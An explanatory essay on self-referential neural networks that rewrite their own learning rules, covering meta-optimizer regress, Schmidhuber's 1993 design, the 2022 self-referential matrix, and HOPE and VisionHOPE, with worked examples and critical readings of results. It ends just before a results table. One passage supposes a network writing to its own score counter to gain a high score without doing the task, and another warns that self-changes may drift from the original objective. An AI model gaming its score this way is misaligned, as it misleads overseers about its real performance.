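# Neural networks that change their own learning rules without a separate meta-optimizer

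## Learning rules, meta-levels and the regress between them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights until the program does something useful, and the learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into those changes. People write the learning rule, and it normally stays the same throughout training. Meta-learning is the attempt to automatically improve the learning rule or the point from which learning starts. It usually needs a second algorithm, the meta-optimizer, to adjust the learning rule, and people also write the meta-optimizer.

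Since the late 1980s, a small line of research has tried to do without the meta-optimizer. It centers on self-referential networks, which can change all of their own variables, including the weights that compute the changes. When such a network changes those weights, it changes how it will learn from then on. If this worked well, people would have to design much less. How much less is hard to say, because something, usually outside the network, still has to judge whether one version of the network is better than another.

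### A network with one weight

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose it is trained on one example, with input 2 and correct output 8, so w should be 4. Training starts from w = 1, so the network outputs 2. A learning rule needs a measure of how bad that output is, called the training loss. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (2 − 8)² = 36.

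Gradient descent, the learning rule behind most current networks, uses the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if w grew a little. At w = 1 the slope is −24, so raising w lowers the loss, and steeply. The rule is

new w = old w − α × slope

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With α = 0.01 the weight moves to 1.24 and the loss falls to about 30.5, which is progress of a slow kind. With α = 0.125 the weight lands on 4 in a single step. With α = 0.25 it jumps to 7, where the output is 14 and the loss is 36 again, and the next step takes it back to 1, and so on for ever. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, each with its own slope, and nobody can read off the right α in advance. In an example that Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, use to introduce the problem, training goes badly with any rate below 0.1 or above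 10, and a person would have to find the good range by experiment.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

The learning rate is a meta-parameter because it governs how the weights w change but does not appear in the network's output. Researchers commonly count the initial value of w as a meta-parameter too. Tuning meta-parameters takes two nested loops. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the inner loop optimizes the weights over the examples of one task, while the outer loop optimizes the learning rate, initial weights and similar settings over a set of tasks. Kirsch (2025) adds in the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research* that the outer loop runs on a slower timescale and stops when testing begins, so only the inner loop runs on a new task and the meta-parameters stay fixed.

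*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) counts any algorithm as meta-learning if it uses experience to improve how a learner learns from further experience. The changes can range from tuning a learning rate to discovering an entire learning algorithm from scratch.

The simplest way to run an outer loop takes a lot of compute, because evaluating each setting of the meta-parameters means training a network with it. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) includes a very small test problem in which the outer loop tunes three settings of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Each outer evaluation trains a tiny network for 20 steps. To get a reference value for the best possible setting, the researchers ran 300 outer steps from each of five starting points, which required about 1,500 short training runs for one instance of the problem.

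A cheaper method adjusts α while the inner loop is still running. In *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017), which credits earlier work by Almeida and colleagues from 1999, gradient descent acts on the learning rate as well as on the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to α turns out to be minus the product of the last two slopes with respect to w (with many weights, a dot product), and so the rule becomes

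new α = old α + κ × (current slope × previous slope)

where κ is one more step size. The rule makes sense without the calculus. Two successive slopes of the same sign mean that the last step stopped short, and α grows. Opposite signs mean that the step went past the bottom, and α shrinks. In the one-weight network with α = 0.01, the first two slopes are −24 and −22.08. With κ = 0.0001 the learning rate rises to about 0.063, and the loss after the second step is 7.5, against 25.8 for a learning rate that stays at 0.01. The method remained a heuristic for a long time; a rigorous theory of when it converges came only with *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025).

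### The regress

The value of κ in that calculation was arbitrary. If κ were ten times larger, the same second step would move the weight to about 13 and raise the loss to 336. κ is a second-order meta-parameter, a number that governs how a meta-parameter changes. A person or another procedure has to choose it, and any such procedure will have constants of its own. The same thing happens in the Adam experiment above, which used Adam to search for the best Adam settings. Nobody had searched in the same way for the settings of the Adam that ran the search.

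Chandra and colleagues built this regress in software that stacks optimizers to any height, each tuning the step size of the one below. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.48% test accuracy, and adding one level that adjusted the step size raised this to 88.35%. The step size had climbed to 0.145 by the end, and a new run fixed at 0.145 throughout did slightly better, at 88.81%. So the extra level mostly recovered what a good guess would have given, which is useful when nobody has one. Taller stacks were also much less sensitive to the step size set at the top. But people still choose that step size and the form of the rule at each level, and every level descends the same loss, which no level can change.

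Kirsch asks whether anything is gained if people must now design the meta-optimizer. He argues that something is, provided that the learning rule it discovers works well on many tasks, because the meta-optimizer itself can then be simple and inefficient. He objects to adding more levels because each addition still leaves some human engineering, so stacking cannot bring it close to zero.

### One network for all the levels

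The alternative to stacking is to put every level into the same network. In an ordinary network, the activations (the signals passing through it) change with every input, while the weights change only when an outside learning rule changes them. A self-referential network computes changes to its own weights, including the weights that compute those changes. Schmidhuber proposed a self-referential weight matrix of this kind in 1993, and *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt it in a more scalable form. A change to the part that computes updates is a step of meta-learning, and a change to how that part revises itself is a step of meta-meta-learning. All these changes happen in the same set of weights, so there is no separate algorithm for a further level to tune.

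A layer that joins 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights but only 100 activations on each side with which to change them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, show that a network that changes all its own weights must therefore use the same activations many times. For instance, it can multiply each number in one list of 100 by each number in another, which yields 10,000 changes from 200 numbers. The network can then change every weight, though it cannot set them all independently in a single step. Humans still choose the wiring that does the multiplying, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber say that their architecture is hard-coded.

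The idea of learning how to learn through self-reference goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, which proposed applying a system's initial learning strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve. Its abstract, reproduced in Langdon's genetic programming bibliography, calls for a system that can inspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts under "some kind of evolutionary pressure", but states that the experiments show no concrete case of self-reference. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-authored, dates early work on concrete self-improvement algorithms to this thesis. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) describes the self-modifying networks he later built on it as perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning.

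The evolutionary pressure is needed because a network that is free to rewrite itself can make itself useless. The part that makes improvements is also changing, so a good record so far guarantees little about the next change.

### Selection

Selection means keeping, copying or running some versions of a system more than others according to a score, called fitness. In the one-weight network, for example, we can make four copies of w = 1 and add a small random number to each, which might give 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Their losses are about 43.6, 38.4, 33.6 and 27.0, so if low loss means high fitness, 1.4 is the fittest. We then discard the others, make four copies of 1.4, add new random numbers and score them again. After enough rounds, the remaining weights are near 4, and we have got there without computing a slope. This simplest version of selection, which keeps only the current best, is called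 hill climbing.

Gradient descent gets more information from each evaluation of the loss than random guessing does. One slope gave both a direction and a steepness, whereas four losses gave only a ranking of four guesses. This hardly matters with one weight, but with a million weights most random changes do nothing useful, so a method that supplies a direction for every weight at once has an enormous advantage.

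Selection needs only a score, so the loss does not have to be smooth, and changes can come from the network itself rather than from gradients or random mutation. Selection also keeps each version whole, so if a network that rewrites its own weights survives because it scored well, its way of rewriting them survives too. A score that measures only task performance can therefore indirectly favour better learning. Kirsch and Schmidhuber designed fitness monotonic execution to use this effect by giving better-scoring self-modifying networks more running time.

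### What can stay fixed when the levels merge

A design can merge the levels in one respect and keep them separate in another. It is therefore hard to compare claims of removing the meta-optimizer without distinguishing what proposes changes, what sets the starting point, and what standard determines which changes stay.

Hill climbing draws its proposed changes from a random number generator with a fixed spread, so the generator is no better at producing good changes in the thousandth round than in the first. In a self-referential network, the current weights compute the next change, so the proposals can improve as the weights change, or get much worse.

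A network that computes its own weight updates still needs initial weights. Schmidhuber's 1993 design adjusts them by ordinary gradient descent, which reintroduces a human-designed outer loop. Kirsch considers other starting points, including random values, a trained language model, and a hand-designed learning algorithm that the network may later replace.

The standard of success, or target, is fixed if the system cannot alter it. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving heuristics, depended heavily on its user, who, as Ren and colleagues recount, interpreted the output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. For a network that learns to balance a pole, a counter of how long the pole stays up can replace that user, and changing the network's weights does not change how the counter works.

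Even a thorough merger should leave the counter outside the network's control, because a network that could write to its own counter could get a high score without balancing the pole. The fixed target also gives the word "improvement" a meaning. Schmidhuber's descriptions keep the target fixed. Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, defines the usefulness of a self-change strictly by performance evaluations from the environment. In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) surrounds the self-modifying code with a framework that lets only "useful" modifications run or survive.

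Gradient descent computes each change from the slope of the loss, so it is hard to separate the proposed change from the target. Selection separates them, because the network can propose any change and the score is applied afterwards. Kirsch wants this outer part to be as simple as possible. A standard evolutionary algorithm has its own fixed recipe for producing variants, and it would stay at the meta-level, where the system could never revise it. Bare selection prescribes no such recipe, but Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether it is still a minimal meta-optimizer and call the question semantic. The question is partly semantic, but whoever writes the score and decides how strongly a high score counts has made two choices that the network cannot undo.

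## A weight matrix that rewrites itself, 1993 and 2022

A network can change its own weights only if its activations can refer to them. In an ordinary network, units send signals through connections but cannot read or change the connections' strengths. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber got around this by giving every weight an address, like a location in a computer's memory.

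### One weight at a time

The 1993 design is a recurrent network. Its units receive the previous step's activations as well as new input, so it can compute over several steps. Besides ordinary inputs and outputs, it has some special units. The evaluation units receive the error of each output, the desired value minus the actual one. The analysing units hold the address of a weight, and one step later an input unit called val takes on that weight's value. The modifying units hold a second address, and a unit called Δ holds a number that the network adds to the weight at that address.

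The addresses are binary, so a network with 1,000 connections needs ten analysing units and ten modifying units. The special units connect to the rest of the network like any others, and their connections have addresses too. The network can therefore change the weights that determine which weight it will change next.

Activations rarely hit an address exactly, so reading and writing have to tolerate some error. Each weight changes by

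new weight = old weight + Δ × g(squared distance between the modifying units' pattern and the weight's address)

where g is 1 at distance zero and falls to nearly 0 a short way off. If the pattern matches one address closely, only that weight changes. Reading works the same way, with val as the sum of all weights, each multiplied by its own g. Each input pattern stays in place for several steps, which gives the network time to read and change some weights before the next pattern arrives.

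A fixed algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts the initial weights after each training sequence to reduce the sum of squared errors. This requires the derivative of every current weight with respect to every initial weight, through all the self-changes in between. With n connections there are n × n of these derivatives, and in Schmidhuber's derivation the work per time step grows as n² × log n. (The abstract omits the square, apparently by mistake.) For 1,000 connections this is roughly ten million operations per step. For a million connections, still a small network by current standards, it is about 20 trillion.

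Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck because every small step makes the loss worse. The addressing probably adds to the problem. A narrow g lets the network change one weight without disturbing the others, but g is flat away from its peak, so gradient descent has no slope to follow there.

In the companion paper on the "introspective" network, Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and left the experiments for later. He claimed that, given enough time and storage, some setting of the weights could in principle let the network compute any computable change to its own learning algorithm. For nearly thirty years, almost nobody tested whether gradient descent would find such a setting.

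### Fast weights, the outer product and the delta rule

The 2022 version drops the addresses and borrows from work in the late 1980s and early 1990s on fast weights, which are weights that a network rewrites while it runs. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe a 1987 network by Hinton and Plaut that had two sets of weights with different learning rates, both trained by gradient descent. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious design, in which one network, the slow net, learns to compute the weight changes of another, the fast net.

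The slow net needs only a few outputs to change the fast weights, because it multiplies two short lists into a whole matrix of changes, an operation called the outer product. The fast weights can then store pairs of a key and a value, so that multiplying the weight matrix by a key returns its value. For example, the outer product of the value (3, 5) and the key (1, 0), written value ⊗ key, is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (5, 0). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (3, 5). Adding a second pair, with key (0, 1) and value (2, 4), changes the rows to (3, 2) and (5, 4), and each key still returns its own value.

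Updating an old pair is harder. If the key (1, 0) should now return (7, 7), adding another outer product makes it return (10, 12), the sum of the old value and the new one. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first looks up what the matrix returns for the key and then adds only the difference:

new W = W + β × (new value − returned value) ⊗ key

Here W is the matrix and β is a learning rate. The matrix returns (3, 5), so the difference is (4, 2). After the update, the key returns (7, 7) if β = 1 and (5, 6), which is halfway, if β = 0.5. As Irie and Gershman point out, the delta rule is again a step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value we want and the value the matrix returns.

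Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, explained why plain addition runs into trouble on long sequences. If the keys are lists of n numbers, the matrix can hold at most n pairs before they start to interfere with one another, so a useful memory has to be able to overwrite. They therefore used the delta rule, and they had the slow net produce β as well, so that the strength of each overwrite depends on the input. Their network, DeltaNet, takes the place of attention in a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. (The title refers to their proof that the add-only version is, apart from a normalising step, the same computation as a cheaper family of Transformers.)

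DeltaNet's slow weights stay fixed after training, so its fast weights adapt to whatever it reads but always by the same rule. Researchers had already tried adding another network to change the slow weights, in the DeltaDelta Net, but the added network's own weights are then fixed. Irie and colleagues remark that such a hierarchy has no end. Stacking optimizers leads to the same regress.

### Four equations

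The self-referential matrix of 2022 does the work of the slow net and the fast net in one matrix W. For each input x it computes

(y, k, q, β) = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

new W = W + σ(β) × (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The first line multiplies the input by the matrix and cuts the result into four pieces. The output y goes on to the next layer of the network, and the other three pieces are used only to change W. The key k selects what to change. The second line looks up v̄, the value that W currently returns for that key. The third line feeds the query q into W to get v, the new value for the key. β sets the size of the change. The sigmoid function σ maps β to a number between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The function φ rescales a list of numbers, typically so that all of them are positive and add up to one, which keeps the updates stable.

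The last line is the delta rule. It moves the matrix's response to the key closer to its current response to the query. Irie and colleagues call k the modifier-key and q the analyser-query, after the modifying and analysing units of the 1993 design. The 1993 network changed one weight per step, whereas here a single step can change every weight in the matrix.

The second pass through W produces v without any additional weights. In DeltaNet, the slow net produces the value directly, and the value has as many numbers as the output. In the self-referential matrix, the value needs one number for every row of W, including the rows that produce the key, the query and the learning rate. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, W has 301 rows and 100 columns, or 30,100 weights, and v has 301 numbers.

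The model computes the output y with the weights from before the update, so each update first affects the output at the next input. In practice, Irie and colleagues also replaced the single learning rate with four, one each for the parts of W that produce the output, the query, the key and the learning rates. The part that produces the output can then, for example, change quickly while the parts that determine the updates barely change.

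### A matrix with four weights

The smallest case has one input and one output, so that W is a column of four weights. Let the output weight be 0.2, the query weight 0.5, the key weight 1.0 and the learning-rate weight 0. Let φ be the identity, which leaves numbers as they are. (The usual φ would turn any single number into 1, the key and the query would look the same, and nothing would ever change.)

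With input 1, the matrix outputs y = 0.2, q = 0.5, k = 1.0 and β = 0, so σ(β) is 0.5. The key's current value, v̄, is the column times 1.0, and the replacement, v, is the column times 0.5, so v − v̄ is minus half the column. Multiplying this difference by σ(β) and by the key, then adding the result to the column, reduces every weight by 25%. The column becomes 0.15, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.

When the matrix receives the same input again, the key is 0.75 and the query is 0.375, so the difference is minus 0.375 times the column. Multiplying this by 0.5 and by the key gives a reduction of about 14%. The change is smaller than the first one because the first update also altered the weights that determine the size of an update. A third presentation gives a reduction of about 10%. In an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, the step would also change between presentations because the slope changes,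 but the learning rate and the rule would stay the same.

The learning rate cannot change in this example because its weight starts at 0, and any percentage of 0 is 0. If the weight starts at 2 instead, σ(β) is 0.88 at the first step. The column then shrinks by 44%, so σ(β) is only about 0.75 at the second step.

Swapping the query and key weights, so that the query weight is 1.0 and the key weight 0.5, makes the column grow instead, by 12.5%, then 16%, then 21%. Each change makes the next one larger, and the weights would grow without limit if φ did not bound the key and query. The matrix therefore depends on a function that people chose and that it cannot alter.

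### Learning new images from a few examples

Irie and colleagues first tested whether the self-changes are useful at all, using few-shot image classification. In each test, the network sees a few labelled images, one at a time, from five classes that are new to it, and must then label one more image from the same classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The initial weights are trained beforehand by gradient descent on many such tests with other classes. Gradient descent is not used during the test, so the network can learn from the labelled images only by changing its own weights.

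The two main datasets were Omniglot, which consists of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, which consists of colour photographs in 100 classes. With one example per class, the self-referential matrix scored 97.4% on Omniglot, against 97.2% for DeltaNet, and the two tied at 47.0% on Mini-ImageNet. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, DeltaNet scored 62.7% and the self-referential matrix 61.4%. On a third dataset, FC100, the self-referential matrix scored 44.5% and DeltaNet 43.2%. A method designed specifically for few-shot learning, with a much larger vision network, had reached 56.1% on FC100.

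Both 1.3-point gaps exceed the reported margins of error, which are between 0.0 and 0.2 points, but those margins only measure how much one trained network's score varies between sets of test images. They leave out the variation between training runs with different random starts, which Irie and colleagues note is typically high on these tasks. From some starts, the network stays near 20% throughout training. I would therefore read nothing into gaps of this size in either direction and would call the results about equal. The self-referential matrix did reach its Mini-ImageNet score with fewer trainable parameters, 3.6 million against 5.5 million.

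The next experiment gave the network a stream of Omniglot characters. It predicted a label for each and received the correct label one step later. After 74 steps the stream switched without notice to Mini-ImageNet, and the network had to learn new classes of a quite different kind of image. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet were nearly level on the first part, at 92.3% and 92.2%. On the second part, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3%, against 50.4% for DeltaNet. Irie and colleagues take this gap as a sign of rapid adaptation.

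The results with the order reversed weaken this reading. With Mini-ImageNet first, before any switch, the self-referential matrix scored 53.5% and DeltaNet 50.7%, a gap of 2.8 points, compared with 2.9 after a switch. So the matrix seems to be somewhat better at Mini-ImageNet in this format whether or not the task has just changed. The Omniglot results show a trace of the expected effect, since the gap grows from 0.1 points when Omniglot comes first to 0.7 when it comes second. Irie and colleagues give no spread for any of these figures, and training in this format was fragile. In many configurations the network got stuck guessing labels that had not yet come up and never learned from the feedback.

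### Six games at once

The largest experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Irie and colleagues used ProcGen, a collection of simple video games that generate their levels automatically, which allows training on some levels and testing on others. They trained three networks of each design, each on six games together for 300 million steps with 200 levels per game. They then tested every network on three sets of 200 new levels.

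All the designs shared the same vision network and differed in the module after it. One design had no memory, and one had an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. The most useful control was the self-referential matrix with its self-changes switched off, which left only the output part of the first equation. The scores below are normalised and averaged over the six games, with the standard deviation in brackets.

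| Module | What changes during a game | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | nothing | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM | activations | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| Matrix without self-changes | nothing | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| Matrix, reset at fixed intervals | all its weights, for a short time | 28.5 (1.2) | 16.1 (2.2) |
| DeltaNet | fast weights, by a fixed rule | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
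| Self-referential matrix | all its weights | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |

On new levels, the self-referential matrix scored 4.7 points higher than the version with self-changes switched off. That gap is more than twice the spread of either, which is decent evidence that the self-changes help. The self-referential matrix's lead over DeltaNet was 1.4 points, smaller than either spread, and DeltaNet was slightly ahead on the training levels. The spreads are rough because the nine scores behind them come from only three trained networks.

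DeltaNet can change its fast weights but not the rule for changing them, and it gains 3.3 of the 4.7 points. If we take the averages at face value, most of the benefit comes from weights that adapt during a game. The remaining 1.4 points might come from an adapting learning rule, but they are too few to distinguish from noise.

During training, gradient descent traced the effect of a self-change over at most 50 steps, but a game can last much longer, so it was unclear whether the changes would stay stable and useful as they accumulated. To test this, Irie and colleagues trained a version that returned to its initial weights every 50 steps. It scored 16.1 on new levels, within the spread of the version with no self-changes. The useful changes therefore build up over more than 50 steps. They may be plain memories of the game or improvements in learning, since a reset erases both. Irie and colleagues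 chose games that do not require memory, and the LSTM's poor score on new levels fits that, but they concede that it is hard to separate self-modification from memory. One can also describe the changing weights simply as a large memory, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) discuss this relation in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*.

The gains also came mostly from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot, and the differences on the other four were small. On Bigfish, the matrix without self-changes scored 15.8 on new levels when trained on that game alone, but 4.7 when trained on all six. With self-changes, it scored 9.0 when trained on all six. The two versions had similar scores when trained on Bigfish alone, so here the self-changes seem to make up for some of the damage from learning six games at once.

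In a further test, Irie and colleagues kept DeltaNet's fast weights and replaced its fixed slow weights with a self-referential matrix. They used four games where memory matters because the player sees only a small patch of the world. On levels it had trained on, the combined network scored 59.0, clearly better than plain DeltaNet's 51.8. On new levels it scored 38.5 against DeltaNet's 38.0, a difference well within the spread.

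### Counting odd and even

None of these tasks requires a network to change how it learns, and Irie and colleagues say they still need to devise tasks that measure self-improvement directly. A later test does show one thing that the self-referential matrix can do and DeltaNet cannot. In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained several designs on parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They then tested them on strings longer than any in training, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction along it was right. The self-referential matrix got 100% of the longer strings right, DeltaNet 11.8% and a standard Transformer 0.1%.

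The likely reason is that tracking parity requires a network to treat the same symbol differently depending on what came before, and a DeltaNet layer computes its key, value and learning rate from the current input alone. The self-referential matrix computes them from its current weights as well, which carry the history. A recurrent DeltaNet, which receives its own previous output as an additional input, also scored 100%, and so did an LSTM. The test therefore shows that self-reference adds computational power to DeltaNet, but also that a network can get that power without a self-modifying learning rule. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber leave the power of self-reference as a question for future work.

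### What gradient descent and the delta rule still decide

In both designs the network takes over part of the outer loop's job by proposing its own changes while it runs, but gradient descent on the task loss still sets the initial weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which builds a continual learner out of the 2022 matrix, describes these weights as encoding the "seed self-modification algorithm". In the ProcGen experiments the matrix returns to this seed at the start of every episode, so it loses any better way of learning it found in the previous game. Improvements carry over between episodes only through gradient descent, so after training they do not carry over at all.

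The matrix also cannot change the form of its update. It sets the key, the query and the learning rate, but it always applies the delta rule to them, and the learning rate cannot exceed 1 because σ does not go higher. Irie and Gershman report that current versions of DeltaNet allow rates of up to 2, and that this lets the network compute more things. With a rate above 1, the matrix can overshoot the new value, which lets it flip a stored quantity back and forth. People found this better learning rule and added it by hand, and the 2022 matrix could not have made the same change to itself, whatever its weights.

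Irie and colleagues used the self-modifying matrix only in place of the attention layers. The vision network and the other Transformer components kept ordinary weights, which were trained by gradient descent and then stayed fixed. The self-modifying matrix could in principle replace any weight matrix, but it is slower. In the games, it processed about 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the network without memory.

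During training, the target was the task loss, which no self-change could alter. While the matrix runs, the delta rule also moves it towards a kind of target by making its response to the key more like its response to the query. The matrix produces this target itself, anew for each input. Irie and Gershman mention that such an internal objective is called a mesa-objective. Gradient descent favours only internal objectives that lowered the task loss on the training tasks. After training, nothing compares the matrix before and after a change and undoes harmful changes, and Irie and colleagues warn that the self-changes may not preserve the original objective in the long run.

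## Self-modifying layers in larger models: HOPE, VisionHOPE and learned continual learning

Irie and colleagues tested their self-referential matrix in small networks, and two later projects put the same mechanism into larger models. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) built a successor called HOPE for language models. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to image recognition, in networks of up to 91 million weights.

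### Levels ordered by speed

Nested Learning treats a model and its training as a set of learning processes, each with its own data, objective, and its own speed, measured in updates per data point. An ordinary Transformer has only the two extreme speeds. Behrouz and colleagues assign an infinite speed to its attention layers, which compute a new output for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a speed of zero to its feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training but stop changing when training ends.

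Nested Learning also places the optimizer on this scale. Many optimizers smooth the steps of gradient descent with momentum, a running average of past slopes. Nested Learning counts this average as a memory with its own learning process. The memory is short, since with the usual decay of 0.9 the last 43 slopes make up about 99% of it. It is also lost when training ends, along with the information it holds about how the model was learning.

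On this view, the inner and outer loops run at two of many possible speeds, and a designer can add loops that run at speeds in between. People still choose how many levels there are, how fast each one runs and what each one optimizes.

Behrouz and colleagues go further and call gradient descent self-referential. In the one-weight network, the slope of −24 is the product of the input, 2, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output, −12. The −12 depends on the current weight, so the weight helps to produce its own next change. But the formula that turns the weight into −12 is derived from the loss by calculus, and no value of the weight can alter it. Schmidhuber's 1993 design aimed at something stronger, because the network itself computes which weight to change and by how much.

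### The self-modifying memory in HOPE

In a Transformer, fixed matrices turn each token into a key, a value and a query. In a model with one layer, a token's key therefore depends only on the token and its position, even if the meaning of the word depends on the rest of the text. HOPE replaces most of these matrices with memories that change as the model reads. There are five of them, for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention, and each is a small two-layer network. For every token, the layer goes through four steps:

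1. The key memory turns the token into a key k, and the value memory turns it into a value v. The other two produce a learning rate η and a retention factor α, which sets how much of the old memory survives.
2. A fixed matrix turns the token into a query, and the content memory's response to the query becomes the layer's output.
3. Each of the five memories receives v as an input, and its response becomes its own target.
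4. Each memory changes so that its response to k moves towards that target.

The third step makes the layer self-referential, because the key memory's current state then helps determine how that memory will change. Behrouz and colleagues first describe a version in which all the memories adapt but share the target v, and they judge that it still lacks self-modification.

If a memory M is a single matrix, the update is

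new M = M (α I − η k ⊗ k) − η (M k − M v) ⊗ k

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The last term is the delta rule of the 2022 matrix, with v in the role of the analyser-query. The k ⊗ k term is an extra correction, which Behrouz and colleagues add because neighbouring tokens are highly correlated and they want each update to take account of what the memory already holds. The delta rule already subtracts the current response M k, so the correction subtracts it a second time. As a result, with a key of length one and α = 1, the response to k settles at half its target.

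Updating the memories after every token would be slow, so HOPE processes text in chunks. It computes all the keys, values and learning rates of a chunk from the memories as they were at the start of the chunk, which lets the hardware handle the tokens in parallel. A change to the learning rule takes effect only in the next chunk.

Gradient descent outside the layer still trains the query matrix and the starting state of every memory over many sequences. Behrouz and colleagues call the learned starting states essential for fast adaptation and stable training. They also chose the squared-error objective that the memories minimise and the form of the update, and the memories cannot change either.

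### Slower memories and continual learning

A network that trains on one task and then another often forgets the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The self-modifying memory is small, so it does little to prevent this on its own. HOPE therefore passes the memory's output through a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. For example, three blocks might update every 8, 64 and 512 tokens, each adding up its errors over its interval and then changing once. If the fastest block overwrites a fact, a slower one may still hold it. Gradient descent trains the blocks' starting states together, so the fact can then return to the fastest block.

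These blocks learn from the gradient of the task loss, not from targets they generate themselves. For a language model, that loss is the error in predicting the next token. The text itself supplies the correct token, so this learning can continue after deployment without labelled data. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a model need not have separate training and test phases. In such a model, the outer loop keeps running at a slower pace, on a loss that the model cannot change.

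Behrouz and colleagues ran a class-incremental test, which gives a model new categories in stages. They took Llama-3 language models, made the feed-forward blocks adaptive at different speeds, and continued training on 15 billion tokens. The tasks were sorting customer queries into 150 intents, banking queries into 77, and Wikipedia abstracts into 70 topics. One control was the same Llama-3 with the same extra training but unchanged blocks, which had to learn the categories from examples in its context. They report that the adapted model was the most accurate on all three datasets. Because the control had the same extra training, this is decent evidence for staggered update speeds. The test doesn't provide evidence for the self-modifying memory, since they changed the feed-forward blocks instead.

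In HOPE, people design the protection against forgetting by choosing the update intervals. Meta-learning can also find this protection. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* does this with the 2022 self-referential weight matrix, and Ren and colleagues count self-referential networks that meta-learn continual-learning algorithms among the recent revivals of the 1993 design. The outer loss has to reward performance on earlier tasks after later ones have arrived, because a loss that scored only the newest task would give gradient descent no reason to find initial weights that preserve what was learned on older tasks. The network can learn how to remember, but whoever writes the loss still decides how much retention counts.

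### Why the update blows up on images

VisionHOPE cuts an image into patches and reads them along the rows, along the columns, and in the reverse of each order. Each of the four orders has its own set of the five memories, stored here as plain matrices and vectors. Peng and colleagues left out HOPE's slower blocks because those need a correct answer to learn from at each step. In text, the next word is that answer, but image patches have no obvious equivalent.

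They found that the update without constraints was unstable. The reason is easier to see after taking M out of the formula as a common factor:

new M = M × (α I − η (2k − v) ⊗ k)

All five memories share the same bracket, so if it stretches one, it can also stretch the value memory. The value memory then produces a larger v, which makes the next bracket stretch more.

An example with single numbers shows how fast this happens. Suppose α is 0.9 and η is 0.5, and both stay constant, although in VisionHOPE they change as well. Suppose also that the key is always 1, since VisionHOPE rescales every key to a length of at most one, and that the value v starts at 4. The bracket is then 0.9 − 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 1.9, so every memory nearly doubles. When the same patch comes again, v is 7.6 and the bracket is 3.7. On the third presentation, v is about 28 and the bracket is about 14. On the fourth, v would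 be about 390.

Peng and colleagues deal with this by limiting η. Their main limit is (1 − α) divided by the distance between k and v. In the example this is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033, and the bracket becomes 0.9 + 0.033 × 2, or about 0.967, so the memories shrink by about 3% instead of almost doubling. The limit is applied smoothly, so steps far below it barely change and larger ones approach it without reaching it. A second limit, 2α divided by the squared length of the key, covers the opposite case, in which a large step overshoots along the direction of the key.

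With both limits in place, Peng and colleagues prove that no memory grows in overall size during a scan. Their proof also shows that the rules for keys, values, learning rate and retention can all change during an image, but not independently of one another. All five memories share the bracket, so each one at any chunk boundary equals its learned starting state multiplied by the same matrix. Multiplying the key memory by that matrix has the same effect as transforming the patch first and then applying the original key memory.

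When Peng and colleagues removed the main limit, the computation diverged early in training. Removing the second limit, which had been active in only 0.0044% of updates at test time, made no difference to accuracy. Replacing the smooth cap with a hard cut-off lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.8%. With the hard cut-off, 49.68% of the steps produced by the learning-rate memory exceeded the limit, so a human-derived formula set the step size for about half of all updates, though the memories still produced α, k and v, which the formula uses.

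The result applies to matrix memories reading images. HOPE's own two-layer memories may behave differently on text.

### How much the self-changes add

Peng and colleagues trained VisionHOPE from scratch on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network classified correctly, for versions that keep one image resolution throughout. DeiT uses attention. Mamba-Reg is recurrent, and its rule for updating its state stays fixed within an image. ViT³ and Vision-TTT change some of their weights while they process an image, but by a largely fixed rule.

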